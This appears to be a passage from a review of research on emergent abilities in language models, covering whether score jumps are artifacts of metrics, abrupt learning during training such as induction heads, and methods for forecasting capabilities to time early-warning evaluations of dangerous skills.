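For a 10-token answer, raising the chance of getting each token right from 50% to 70% adds less than 3 percentage points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 32. On a chart of exact-match scores, the first improvement is almost invisible and the second looks like a breakthrough, although per-token accuracy rose by the same amount each time. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With 100 tokens, the score is only 0.003% when each token has a 90% chance of being right, but 37% when that chance is 99%.

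Small tests make the curve look even flatter. If a model's true success rate is 0.1%, a tester with 100 questions will see a score of zero about nine times in ten, and may conclude that the model can't do the task. The tester would need 10,000 questions to expect even ten successes. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of resolution, since a test with 100 questions can't produce a score between zero and 1%. The third cause they name is a shortage of large models to test, which leaves wide gaps in the survey's curves.

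The formula assumes that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not. If a model's mistakes cluster in the same answers, more answers are entirely correct than the formula predicts, so accuracy rises more gradually. The formula therefore shows what can happen, but it needs to be checked against real models.

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer is a single letter and no errors can accumulate. Wei and colleagues had cited these tests as evidence that the lack of partial credit couldn't fully explain emergence. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, since the model gets the point only if it assigns the right option a higher probability than any other. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from zero to one.

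In the general form given by *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), each answer has an underlying quality Z that improves with scale, and the test score is how often Z exceeds a threshold. The score jumps if the questions are all about equally hard for the model, because the answers cross the threshold together, but it rises gradually if the questions vary widely in difficulty. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore produce a jump but doesn't always, which fits the 58 BIG-bench tasks on which scores rose smoothly.

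### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic, using the four GPT-3 models then publicly available from OpenAI, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores jumped as model size increased when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, and the scores rose gradually with model size. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance under exact match. As the formula predicts, exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

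This is the most direct evidence in the paper, because only the scoring of the same outputs changed. But with four models, the largest 26 times the size of the second largest, showing that a curve is smooth is about as hard as showing that it is abrupt.

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the later literature, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) raise two further objections. They doubt that token edit distance measures skill at arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 when the right sum is 9724, this score counts a single error, although the answer is off by 7,000. They also note that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the exact-match results from the larger test on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest.

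The first objection misses the point of the experiment, which was to find out whether the models' outputs changed gradually. Token edit distance can show this even if it is a poor measure of arithmetic. The second objection is stronger. A logarithmic axis shows that small success rates were already rising, but someone who relied on the model's sums would still have experienced the change from 10% to nearly 100% as a leap.

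Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other model families, so they used published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if emergence were a property of models and tasks, it should appear under any reasonable scoring rule. They applied a formula from the BIG-bench paper that divides a model family's total change in score by the typical change from one model size to the next. By this measure, emergence appeared under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred scoring rules. In the list Wei compiled by hand, more than 92% of the BIG-bench cases appeared under one of two rules, exact match or multiple-choice grade.

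The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench tasks used those two rules. If nine tasks in ten used them, about nine in ten of the emergent cases would fall under them whatever the cause. Berti and colleagues also object to the cut-off. They say Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if the total change in score was at least 100 times the typical change from one model to the next. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5, though many people would call the rise to 90% a jump.

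LaMDA's scores had jumped on several BIG-bench tasks under multiple-choice grade. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked up its results on the same tasks under the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. For a two-option question, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right option. This comparison is better evidence than the 92% figure because it holds the task and the models constant, but Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in it and say that one of them had not shown a jump in the first place.

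Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps in image models, where to their knowledge nobody had reported any. In one experiment, small networks compressed photographs and then reconstructed them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the share of photographs whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply. In two other experiments, networks classified handwritten characters with smoothly increasing accuracy. When the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set of up to five characters right, an ability seemed to emerge. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but they don't show that this happened in any particular language task.

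### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Wei and colleagues had already made some comparisons of this kind in the appendix to their survey. For six BIG-bench tasks, they charted LaMDA's loss on the correct answers next to its ordinary scores. Loss improved even among the smaller models, whose scores stayed near chance. This supports the critique, which came out a year later. But on the tasks where the model had to write an answer, the loss curve also bent at about the scale where the score rose sharply. In his 2023 reply, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei singled out one of these tasks, converting words from the International Phonetic Alphabet to ordinary spelling. Its loss curve has a large kink that the results of smaller models would not have predicted.

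The same appendix reports that scores on three tasks still jumped under every scoring rule BIG-bench offered, including rules that give partial credit. This evidence is weaker than it seems because partial-credit scores can also jump when a model improves only slightly. One of the rules was BLEU, a common measure of translation quality that counts matching runs of one to four words. If no run of four words matches, the standard version gives zero, however many single words are right. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated BLEU and another partial-credit rule, ROUGE-L-Sum, and found that a small change in the per-token error rate could sharply change either score. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation, measured by BLEU, as evidence of emergence under a continuous score, but a jump in BLEU is not enough to show that.

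Wei also answers critics who attribute emergence to the way the charts are drawn. Charts of emergence usually space model sizes logarithmically, so that each tenfold increase takes up the same width. Wei redrew the GPT-3 arithmetic curve on a linear axis, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. Another objection is that any curve would look smooth with enough models on it. Wei replies that nobody trains models at such fine intervals. Even if someone did, nobody could tell from the flat part of the curve when the rise would begin.

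On some tasks, larger models first do worse and then suddenly better, a pattern that is harder to attribute to scoring. Wei doubts that any other metric would make such a curve smooth or predictable. All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate or hide an improvement, but it can't make the score fall if a model's answers to every question are steadily improving. When the score falls and then rises, something about the answers must have got worse before it got better, though that reversal need not be abrupt.

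By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve tests. They analysed scores for 1,186 openly available models on six of the tests and for 4,569 models on six harder ones. However, they pooled models from many developers, and if each family improves suddenly at a different size, the average over all of them will still rise gradually. Their result is therefore better evidence about the field as a whole than about what one developer will see when it scales up its own model.

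*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Later experiments, including those in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), found abrupt changes under continuous scores as well, mostly by looking at how models learn during training.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "emergence". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) points out that in physics and biology the term does not require a sudden change. A fluid's pressure and flow are emergent because physicists can predict them without tracking each molecule. By this standard, a jump in a test score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and researchers would have to find a new, simpler organisation inside the network. *Why are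 LLMs' abilities emergent?*, by the philosopher Havlík (2025), agrees that the argument over metrics misses the central issue, but argues that neural networks do have emergent properties in the scientific sense. Neither view helps a developer decide when to test, which depends only on whether the ability was predictable and how quickly it grew.

### Whether a smoother score is the right one

Defenders of emergent abilities reply to Schaeffer and colleagues that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. Wei points out that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 has no use for the answer 37. Anderljung and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which people judge by how often they crash. On this view, gradual improvement in some underlying probability does little to reassure people if the useful or harmful result still appears suddenly.

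Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this reply. They write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no research on whether people's judgements have thresholds of this kind.

Whether harm is all-or-nothing depends on the task and on who is using the model. A program written to break into a computer either gets in or doesn't. But a skilled programmer can repair a nearly correct one, so a model can be useful to such a person well before it passes an exact test. The same program is useless to a novice who can't find the mistake. The danger from a model could therefore seem to grow gradually if its users are experts but appear suddenly if they are novices.

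Whether a low success rate is dangerous also depends on how easily a misuser can try again. If checking an attempt is quick and easy, as when an attacker can run each attempt against a private copy of the target, a success rate of 0.1% may already be dangerous, even though a 100-question test would probably show no successes. If each attempt takes weeks of laboratory work, the same rate probably isn't dangerous, because the misuser would need to succeed within the first few tries.

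A second reply is that smooth substitutes may not be reliable predictors of all-or-nothing scores. Anderljung and colleagues accept that a substitute might help with forecasting, but a forecaster usually has several to choose from, they give different forecasts, and the forecaster may not learn which was right until the larger model exists. Wei agrees that a substitute with real predictive power would be "very significant", but had seen no substantial evidence of one by 2023. The loss curves in the survey had improved steadily while scores were flat, but Wei and colleagues could not use them to predict where the scores would rise sharply.

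The survey's multiple-choice results illustrate the difficulty. On three tasks, Wei and colleagues plotted LaMDA's loss on the right and wrong options separately. Both fell as the models grew, so larger models assigned higher probability to all the listed options. The two curves separated only at a certain scale, and accuracy then rose. Someone who tracked only the loss on the right options would have seen steady progress long before the model could distinguish them from the wrong ones. The gap between the curves would have been more informative, but that is much easier to see in hindsight.

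### From a smooth curve to a forecast

A test score can jump while the model improves gradually, so a steep curve is not, by itself, evidence that something changed suddenly inside the network. All-or-nothing scoring, a small test or too few models tested can each produce such a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues showed this for GPT-3's arithmetic using the model's actual outputs, and made it plausible for many BIG-bench tasks.

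Their paper says outright that some emergent abilities of language models might be genuinely abrupt while others are artifacts. The publicity went further. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer says that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, and the article suggests that people can perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models.

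That conclusion would follow only if a smooth curve let developers forecast the score on a dangerous task, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not show that it does. They explained jumps in existing models but did not use results from small models to predict how a larger, untested one would score.

To make such a forecast, the forecaster has to extend the smooth curve to the planned model and then convert the result into a success rate. Both steps can go wrong, and the conversion magnifies small errors. If the new model is forecast to get each token right 90% of the time, give or take five percentage points, its predicted success rate on a ten-token answer ranges from 20% to 60%. On a task with 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds 13% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds 37% of the time. Few forecasts of a new model's ability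 are precise enough to distinguish 98% from 99%.

A smooth curve can also be very steep. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. If the answer has three digits and errors are independent, the chance of getting each digit right rose from 43% to 93%. The need to get all three digits right therefore explains only part of the rise. The loss per digit fell by a factor of about 11 while the model grew by a factor of 13. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 13-fold increase in parameters reduces the part of the average loss that depends on model size by a factor of only about 2.4. A developer who expected addition to improve smoothly, but at the same rate as text prediction in general, would have badly underestimated the larger model's ability to add.

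Many dangerous tasks, such as writing a working cyberattack, also have no single right answer whose probability a forecaster could track. Researchers have since developed forecasting methods that start from smooth scores, with mixed success.

The critique is still useful for early warning. Schaeffer and colleagues advise anyone predicting how models will scale to use continuous scores or, failing that, enough test questions to measure low success rates accurately. If a dangerous ability grows gradually while its score stays flat, a developer who follows this advice can detect it in smaller models and earlier checkpoints.

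## Whether abilities appear abruptly inside a training run

A developer who tracks a score with no pass mark, such as loss or the probability of the right answer, gets early warning only if that score changes gradually. Comparing finished models of different sizes can't show whether it does, because the sizes are too far apart. Several groups have therefore followed individual models through training, checkpoint by checkpoint, measuring such scores or examining what changed inside the network. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain some of the jumps they found, but nearly all of those jumps are in small models doing narrow tasks.

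### Induction heads

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network built around components called attention heads. For each token in the input, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, and draws information mainly from those with the highest weights. These weights make up the head's attention pattern, which develops during training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic studied induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and "Marie" appears again, an induction head makes "Curie" more probable. This takes two heads in different layers, so an ordinary transformer with only one layer can't do it. One head records, at each position, which token came just before, and the other uses that record to find the token that followed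 the earlier "Marie".

The team linked these heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to use what came earlier in its input. The team measured this ability as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. In models with at least two layers, the drop was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens into training, reached roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of the run. For large models, the increase happened within the first 1–2% of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was big enough to leave a bump in the overall loss curve.

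The evidence that induction heads caused the improvement is strongest for small models, where removing them greatly reduced in-context learning. When the team changed the design so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models also showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. For large models the evidence is mainly correlational. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar pattern in small transformers, whose loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed.

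Olsson and colleagues warn that dangerous behaviour could also emerge abruptly. They add that few abilities would show up in the loss curve as this one did. Learning arithmetic, for example, would change the curve only microscopically.

### Jumps in the Pythia models

The most detailed evidence comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, in which Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs per size, each starting from different random parameters. Each run has 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart, which is about 2 billion tokens or 0.7% of the run.

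Each task was a single prompt with one correct next token:

- **Copying:** finish the second copy of a string that appears twice.
- **In-context repetition:** complete "atten" with "tion", given that the word appeared earlier.
- **Pattern completion:** give the next number in a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification:** name the person who receives something, as in "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to".

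In the runs the paper charts, the probability of the right token stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. On the copying task, the probability jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the rise varied between runs, even among models of the same size. Larger models learned copying earlier on average. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but some smaller models never did.

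These charts don't rule out a slow build-up, because plotting probability can hide early progress, much as exact-match scoring does. If the probability of the right token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the loss on that token halves, from 9.2 to 4.6, but both probabilities look like zero on a chart. A developer tracking the loss on the right answer might therefore see it start to fall before the jump.

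Baherwani and colleagues also looked for the cause. For each task, they took the first checkpoint that had the ability and the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the later model and recorded every head's attention pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier model, replacing one head's pattern at a time with the later model's and leaving the parameters unchanged. Finally, they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads that had made the most difference together, which closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. For copying, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied, much like the pair in an induction head.

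The earlier model could therefore already do most of the processing, but it attended to the wrong parts of its input. The team showed this only for the last checkpoint before the jump, since they didn't insert the patterns into earlier ones. The method also needs a model that already has the ability, so it can explain a jump afterwards but can't predict one.

Experiments on artificial tasks suggest why attention patterns might form suddenly. In one, the network received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit was 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits were 1, and the network had to learn which three. Knowing two of them doesn't help predict the output, because it still depends entirely on the third. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the network learned one of the output bits. In a harder version, with eight relevant bits instead of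 three, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. In a second artificial task, longer inputs made the flat stretches longer, even though the rule stayed the same.

### How averages hide jumps

If chance determines when a model learns something, it may also determine whether the model learns it by the end of training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* uses this to explain jumps in performance between model sizes. The researchers trained 200 small transformers of each size on a simplified form of addition, with numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. At many sizes, the scores fell into two groups, with some runs able to handle the longer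 numbers and others mostly failing.

As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
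| Medium | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Very large | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

No single run in this example scores near 30.5% or 56%. Charts usually show one run per size, so they could show a sudden jump or a fairly steady pattern, depending on luck. In a counting task, the researchers found that some seeds gave an abrupt curve and others a nearly straight one.

The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a smooth score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. Success did appear suddenly as they added layers, with the first successful runs at three layers, and single-layer networks failed however wide they were. Networks seem to need a minimum size, above which chance decides which runs succeed.

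Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so the team ran a more realistic test on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the 500-million-parameter version to different random values 80 times, and each time retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25% or more. When the share was above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version had no group near zero when the share was 10%.

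The split also appears in the loss on exam questions, but not in the loss on ordinary training text. Still, the split is weaker evidence than it looks. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the models near zero had mostly failed to learn to reply with one of the options. The experiment therefore shows whether models learned the answer format, and these models had already been through pretraining once.

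This matters for early warning because a developer can't know beforehand which group its one large run will fall into. It can, however, afford to train small models repeatedly. If a fifth of the runs at some small size acquire an ability, a developer that trains one such model has an 80% chance of missing it, while one that trains ten has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. Some abilities that seem to appear suddenly at large scale may therefore be detectable in a minority of small models.

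Test scores and loss are averages too. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model learns to copy different strings at different steps, although it uses many of the same heads for all of them. In the 410-million-parameter models, the most important heads for two different strings overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance. If a model suddenly becomes able to answer each of a test's 1,000 questions at a different point, spread evenly over the run, its score will still rise in a straight line.

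*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that sudden improvements happen throughout training but are hidden by the average loss. Its method groups pieces of text whose loss changes in similar ways during training. It found groups that matched recognisable skills in both artificial arithmetic and English text. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) also reports a shift in a model's vocabulary that the loss curve didn't show, but it studied only one model, with 3.6 million parameters.

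A smooth curve is therefore poor evidence that a model learns each part of a skill gradually. This may not matter much to a developer worried about a broad skill, because scores on a test that covers many parts of it will still rise gradually. A narrow ability that is dangerous by itself would be harder to detect.

### Thresholds in larger models

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* covers much larger models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers gave every checkpoint twelve tests. On eight of them, scores improved from the start of training. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems. On these, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, after which their scores climbed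 gradually.

This is a threshold but not a sudden jump, and it still appears when the scoring changes. On the two exams, the probability that the models gave to the right option also began to improve only at about the same loss. The Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities given to all four options, improved earlier, but it stayed no better than 0.75, the value for a model that gives every option 25%. Even a smooth score like this can improve without the model learning anything about the subject. A model that puts 70% on an option picked at random and 10% on each of the others averages 1.02, and it can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less sure of its guesses.

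These results can't show whether performance on individual questions improved abruptly, because each score is an average over many questions and the checkpoints were about 43 billion tokens apart, roughly twenty times the spacing in Pythia.

The loss threshold of 2.2 is hard to use as a warning line because it applies only to this kind of training text and this way of dividing it into tokens, and developers can find a threshold only by training a model past it. Models with the same loss can also have different abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) compares two ways of teaching an existing model a new language. In the Basque experiment, one version of Meta's Llama 2 was trained on Basque text alone and another on Basque with some English mixed in. Their perplexity fell along nearly the same curve, but the version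 with English gained 8 points on Basque tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never improved sharply.

According to Berti and colleagues, the researchers explained the difference by testing both versions on puzzles that a model can solve only by working out the rule from examples in the prompt. The Basque-only version lost almost all of its in-context learning within 2,000 steps, while the version with English kept over 94% of it.

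### The in-context learning explanation

Lu and colleagues (2024) give in-context learning a much larger role, arguing that most supposedly emergent abilities aren't new abilities. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team tested four model families, including GPT-3 and LLaMA, on 22 tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did little better than chance on all but two tasks, one testing remembered facts and the other testing grammar with made-up words. Havlík quotes the team's conclusion that the abilities come from "a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge". Models fine-tuned to follow instructions do better without examples, which Lu's team attributes to an implicit form of in-context learning.

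If this explanation is right and models only apply examples and remembered facts, they would probably not work out a new and harmful plan by themselves. Misuse would still be a risk, since a malicious user can supply the examples, and the remembered facts may themselves be dangerous.

The explanation would not make abilities arrive gradually either. In-context learning appeared within a narrow window of training in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. Knowledge can also arrive suddenly. Gu and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Berti and colleagues summarise, trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. If the biographies made up too small a share of the text, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a certain share, or a certain model size, it began to learn them, and the change also showed in the loss.

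In-context learning also does not easily explain why large models can do things that small ones can't, because Olsson and colleagues found it about equally strong, by their measure, in models of very different sizes. However, their measure is an average over ordinary text and may be a poor indicator of how well a model uses worked examples.

Berti and colleagues reply that newer models have made Lu and colleagues' findings out of date. They point to OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a test of PhD-level science questions. Such scores make it hard to argue that models can do little without examples, but they don't show where the ability comes from. o3 and similar models had also undergone a great deal of reinforcement learning, unlike the models Lu and colleagues tested.

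Havlík sees no basis for crediting an ability to the prompt rather than the model, because inside the network a worked example is a pattern of activity like any other input. The experiments still show that the models needed examples, but his argument suggests that this result is about how to draw an ability out. The Basque experiment fits that view. In-context learning seems to be necessary for many test results, but it doesn't seem to be the whole ability behind them.

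### From copying a string to breaking into a network

The largest Pythia model in these experiments has less than 1/400 as many parameters as GPT-3, and every task ends with a single token. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Nearly all of the experiments also concern text prediction, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning, which now contributes much of what models can do, produces similar jumps.

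It is also unclear how long a jump would take in a large run. In Pythia, copying appeared within 0.7% of the run, or about 2 billion tokens. A jump that took the same share of a six-month run would last about 30 hours. But if it took the same number of tokens, and the run used 10 trillion, it would last less than an hour.

None of these papers shows that a composite skill such as hacking appears abruptly. A model's success rate against one network could jump when the model learns the last skill it needs. But different networks require different skills, so a test covering many practice networks could show a series of small gains even if the model learned each skill suddenly.

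## How well capabilities can be forecast

Developers would have much less need to test a model during training if they knew in advance what it would be able to do. Forecasting has improved considerably since 2023. It works best for average performance across many tasks and for tasks that smaller models sometimes complete, and worst for specific dangerous skills that no existing model has shown. Early-warning tests are mainly meant to detect those skills.

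### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described two forecasts that it had made from much smaller models. One was of the model's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of the training data. OpenAI trained small models by the same methods and fitted this formula to their losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training computation, c is the loss that would remain however large C became, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative. Each small model used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and it was very accurate.

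The other forecast was of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that a computer scores by running the code. OpenAI based it on models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's computation. It fitted a formula to the average of −log(pass rate), which fell smoothly as computation grew. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% is as large as one from 10% to 100%, so even a small model's rare successes show up as progress.

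This method can't use a problem that a small model never solves, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. OpenAI had predicted how reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that smaller models could sometimes solve, but made no prediction for the hardest problems, where a new ability would have been most likely to appear. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some abilities remain hard to predict.

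### From scale to loss, and from loss to a score

Many forecasters now work in two steps. They use a scaling law to predict the new model's loss, and then convert the loss into a test score with an S-shaped curve fitted to earlier models. The usual curve is the logistic function:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

- L is the predicted loss.
- b is the score that a model gets by guessing, and a is the most it can gain above that.
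- L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway up.
- k sets how steep the rise is. (The letters a, b and e have different meanings here from those in the scaling laws; e is now the base of natural logarithms.)

The first step is less reliable than GPT-4's example suggests. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on one with 268 million. The result depended mostly on how carefully they had tuned the small models' training settings, such as the size of each parameter update. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64 the law was rough, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings, so a forecaster who tunes too little mistakes the effects of poor tuning in small models for effects of scale. Even after thorough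 tuning, small errors compound when the forecaster extends the curve a long way.

The second step fails more often. If the earlier models all score near zero, many curves fit their scores equally well. Suppose the best existing model has a loss of 2.3 and the planned one will have a loss of 2.0. With k = 25 and no credit for guessing, a curve centred on L₀ = 2.0 predicts that the existing model will score 0.06% and the new one 50%. A curve centred on 1.85 predicts practically zero for the existing model and 2% for the new one. In both cases, the existing model would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test, so the forecaster couldn't use the result to choose between the curves.

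A further difficulty with multiple-choice tests is that accuracy depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice tests. The probability that a model gave to the right answer, out of everything it might have written, was closely related to scale, but the relationship weakened at each stage of turning that probability into an accuracy score. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 0.02 to 0.04. If the leading wrong option stays at 0.03, the answer becomes correct, but if it rises to 0.05, the answer is still wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong options change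 with scale, which a scaling law for average loss doesn't show.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results and found that scores followed the expected trend closely on only 39% of tasks. On the others, scores jumped, got worse with scale or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could also alter the trend. A good fit on one task is therefore a poor reason to trust the same method on another, though other methods may be able to predict scores on some of the remaining 61%.

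Loss is a better guide to capabilities when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues cite research in which models trained on the same data had about the same abilities whenever their losses matched, even if they differed in size or design. A developer may be able to keep the data the same within a single series of experiments, but companies rarely do so from one commercial model to the next.

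### Getting information from models that fail

Several newer methods try to measure progress in models that score zero. One is to fine-tune small models on the task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that scores begin to rise in smaller models after fine-tuning, and in smaller models still with more fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, fitted a formula to the shift, and used it to estimate where the rise would begin without fine-tuning. They tested this on MMLU, maths word problems, common-sense questions and a test of grammar. In some cases they could correctly predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would beat chance.

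Forecasting a skill by fine-tuning small models on it has worked only in some cases, and only for models trained with up to four times as much compute, which is a short range. The method also needs a set of solved examples. To forecast a dangerous skill, a developer would have to collect such examples and deliberately teach the skill to its small models.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier instead. They put part of a worked solution in the prompt, either its opening or the whole text with some words hidden. In another version, a stronger "teacher" model influences each token that the tested model writes. As the amount of help increases, scores rise smoothly, even for models that score near zero without it. The researchers then fit one formula to all the scores:

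score = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

- C is the logarithm (base 10) of the training computation, or of the number of parameters.
- H is the amount of help, with zero for the original test.
- σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.
- A and B are the upper and lower limits of the S-curve, and F is a floor below which the predicted score can't fall.
- β₁, β₂ and β₃ are fitted constants.

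The formula adds C and H, so help can substitute for computation. One unit of help is worth β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in computation. To forecast a larger model, the researchers enter its computation and set H to zero.

Their most detailed experiment tested Delphi, a series of open models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations, on a set of school-level maths word problems. Without help, models scored near zero until about 10²² operations. When the prompt included a solution with half its words hidden, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upwards scored above 7%. Using the teacher method and only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, the researchers forecast the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. The forecast from a standard law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when they added models with up to 10²²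 operations. Across several model families and three tests, the teacher method had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for standard laws.

These are the most encouraging results so far for forecasting a rise from zero, though the researchers made the forecasts for models whose scores already existed. Their main results also leave out cases in which every model in a family scored zero. This is reasonable for comparing two methods, since another zero is easy to forecast, but it leaves little evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that then failed to appear. A developer considering whether to pause training because of such a forecast would want to know this false-alarm rate.

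Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) also use worked solutions in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, but the model only reads them. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise the important steps when it sees them. At each token of an expert's solution, the researchers record whether the model would have chosen the same token, how far down its list of candidates that token was, and how certain the model was. They combine ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 indicators.

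The researchers used the indicators to rank 18 reasoning models on six difficult tests, including competition mathematics and programming. They chose a combination of indicators using four of the tests and checked it on the other two. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on ordinary web text. In a separate experiment, they followed models through training and extended the trend over an 18-fold increase in computation, with about half the error of existing methods. No single indicator worked best on every test, so anyone using the method on a new skill has to assume that a combination chosen on other skills will also work for that one.

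Another approach is to look for opposing trends behind a flat average. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the 14,042 questions in MMLU by how well small models answered them, and tracked each group across 56 models. As models got larger, performance on the hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easy ones rose, fell and then rose again. Below a certain scale the two trends roughly cancelled out, and the average rose sharply once both groups were improving.

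One of the hard questions asks in which case heat doesn't flow. Small models gave the correct option the lowest probability of the four. One of the options they favoured would have been right without the word "doesn't". They had learned enough physics to favour a wrong answer, but they hadn't learned to take account of the negation.

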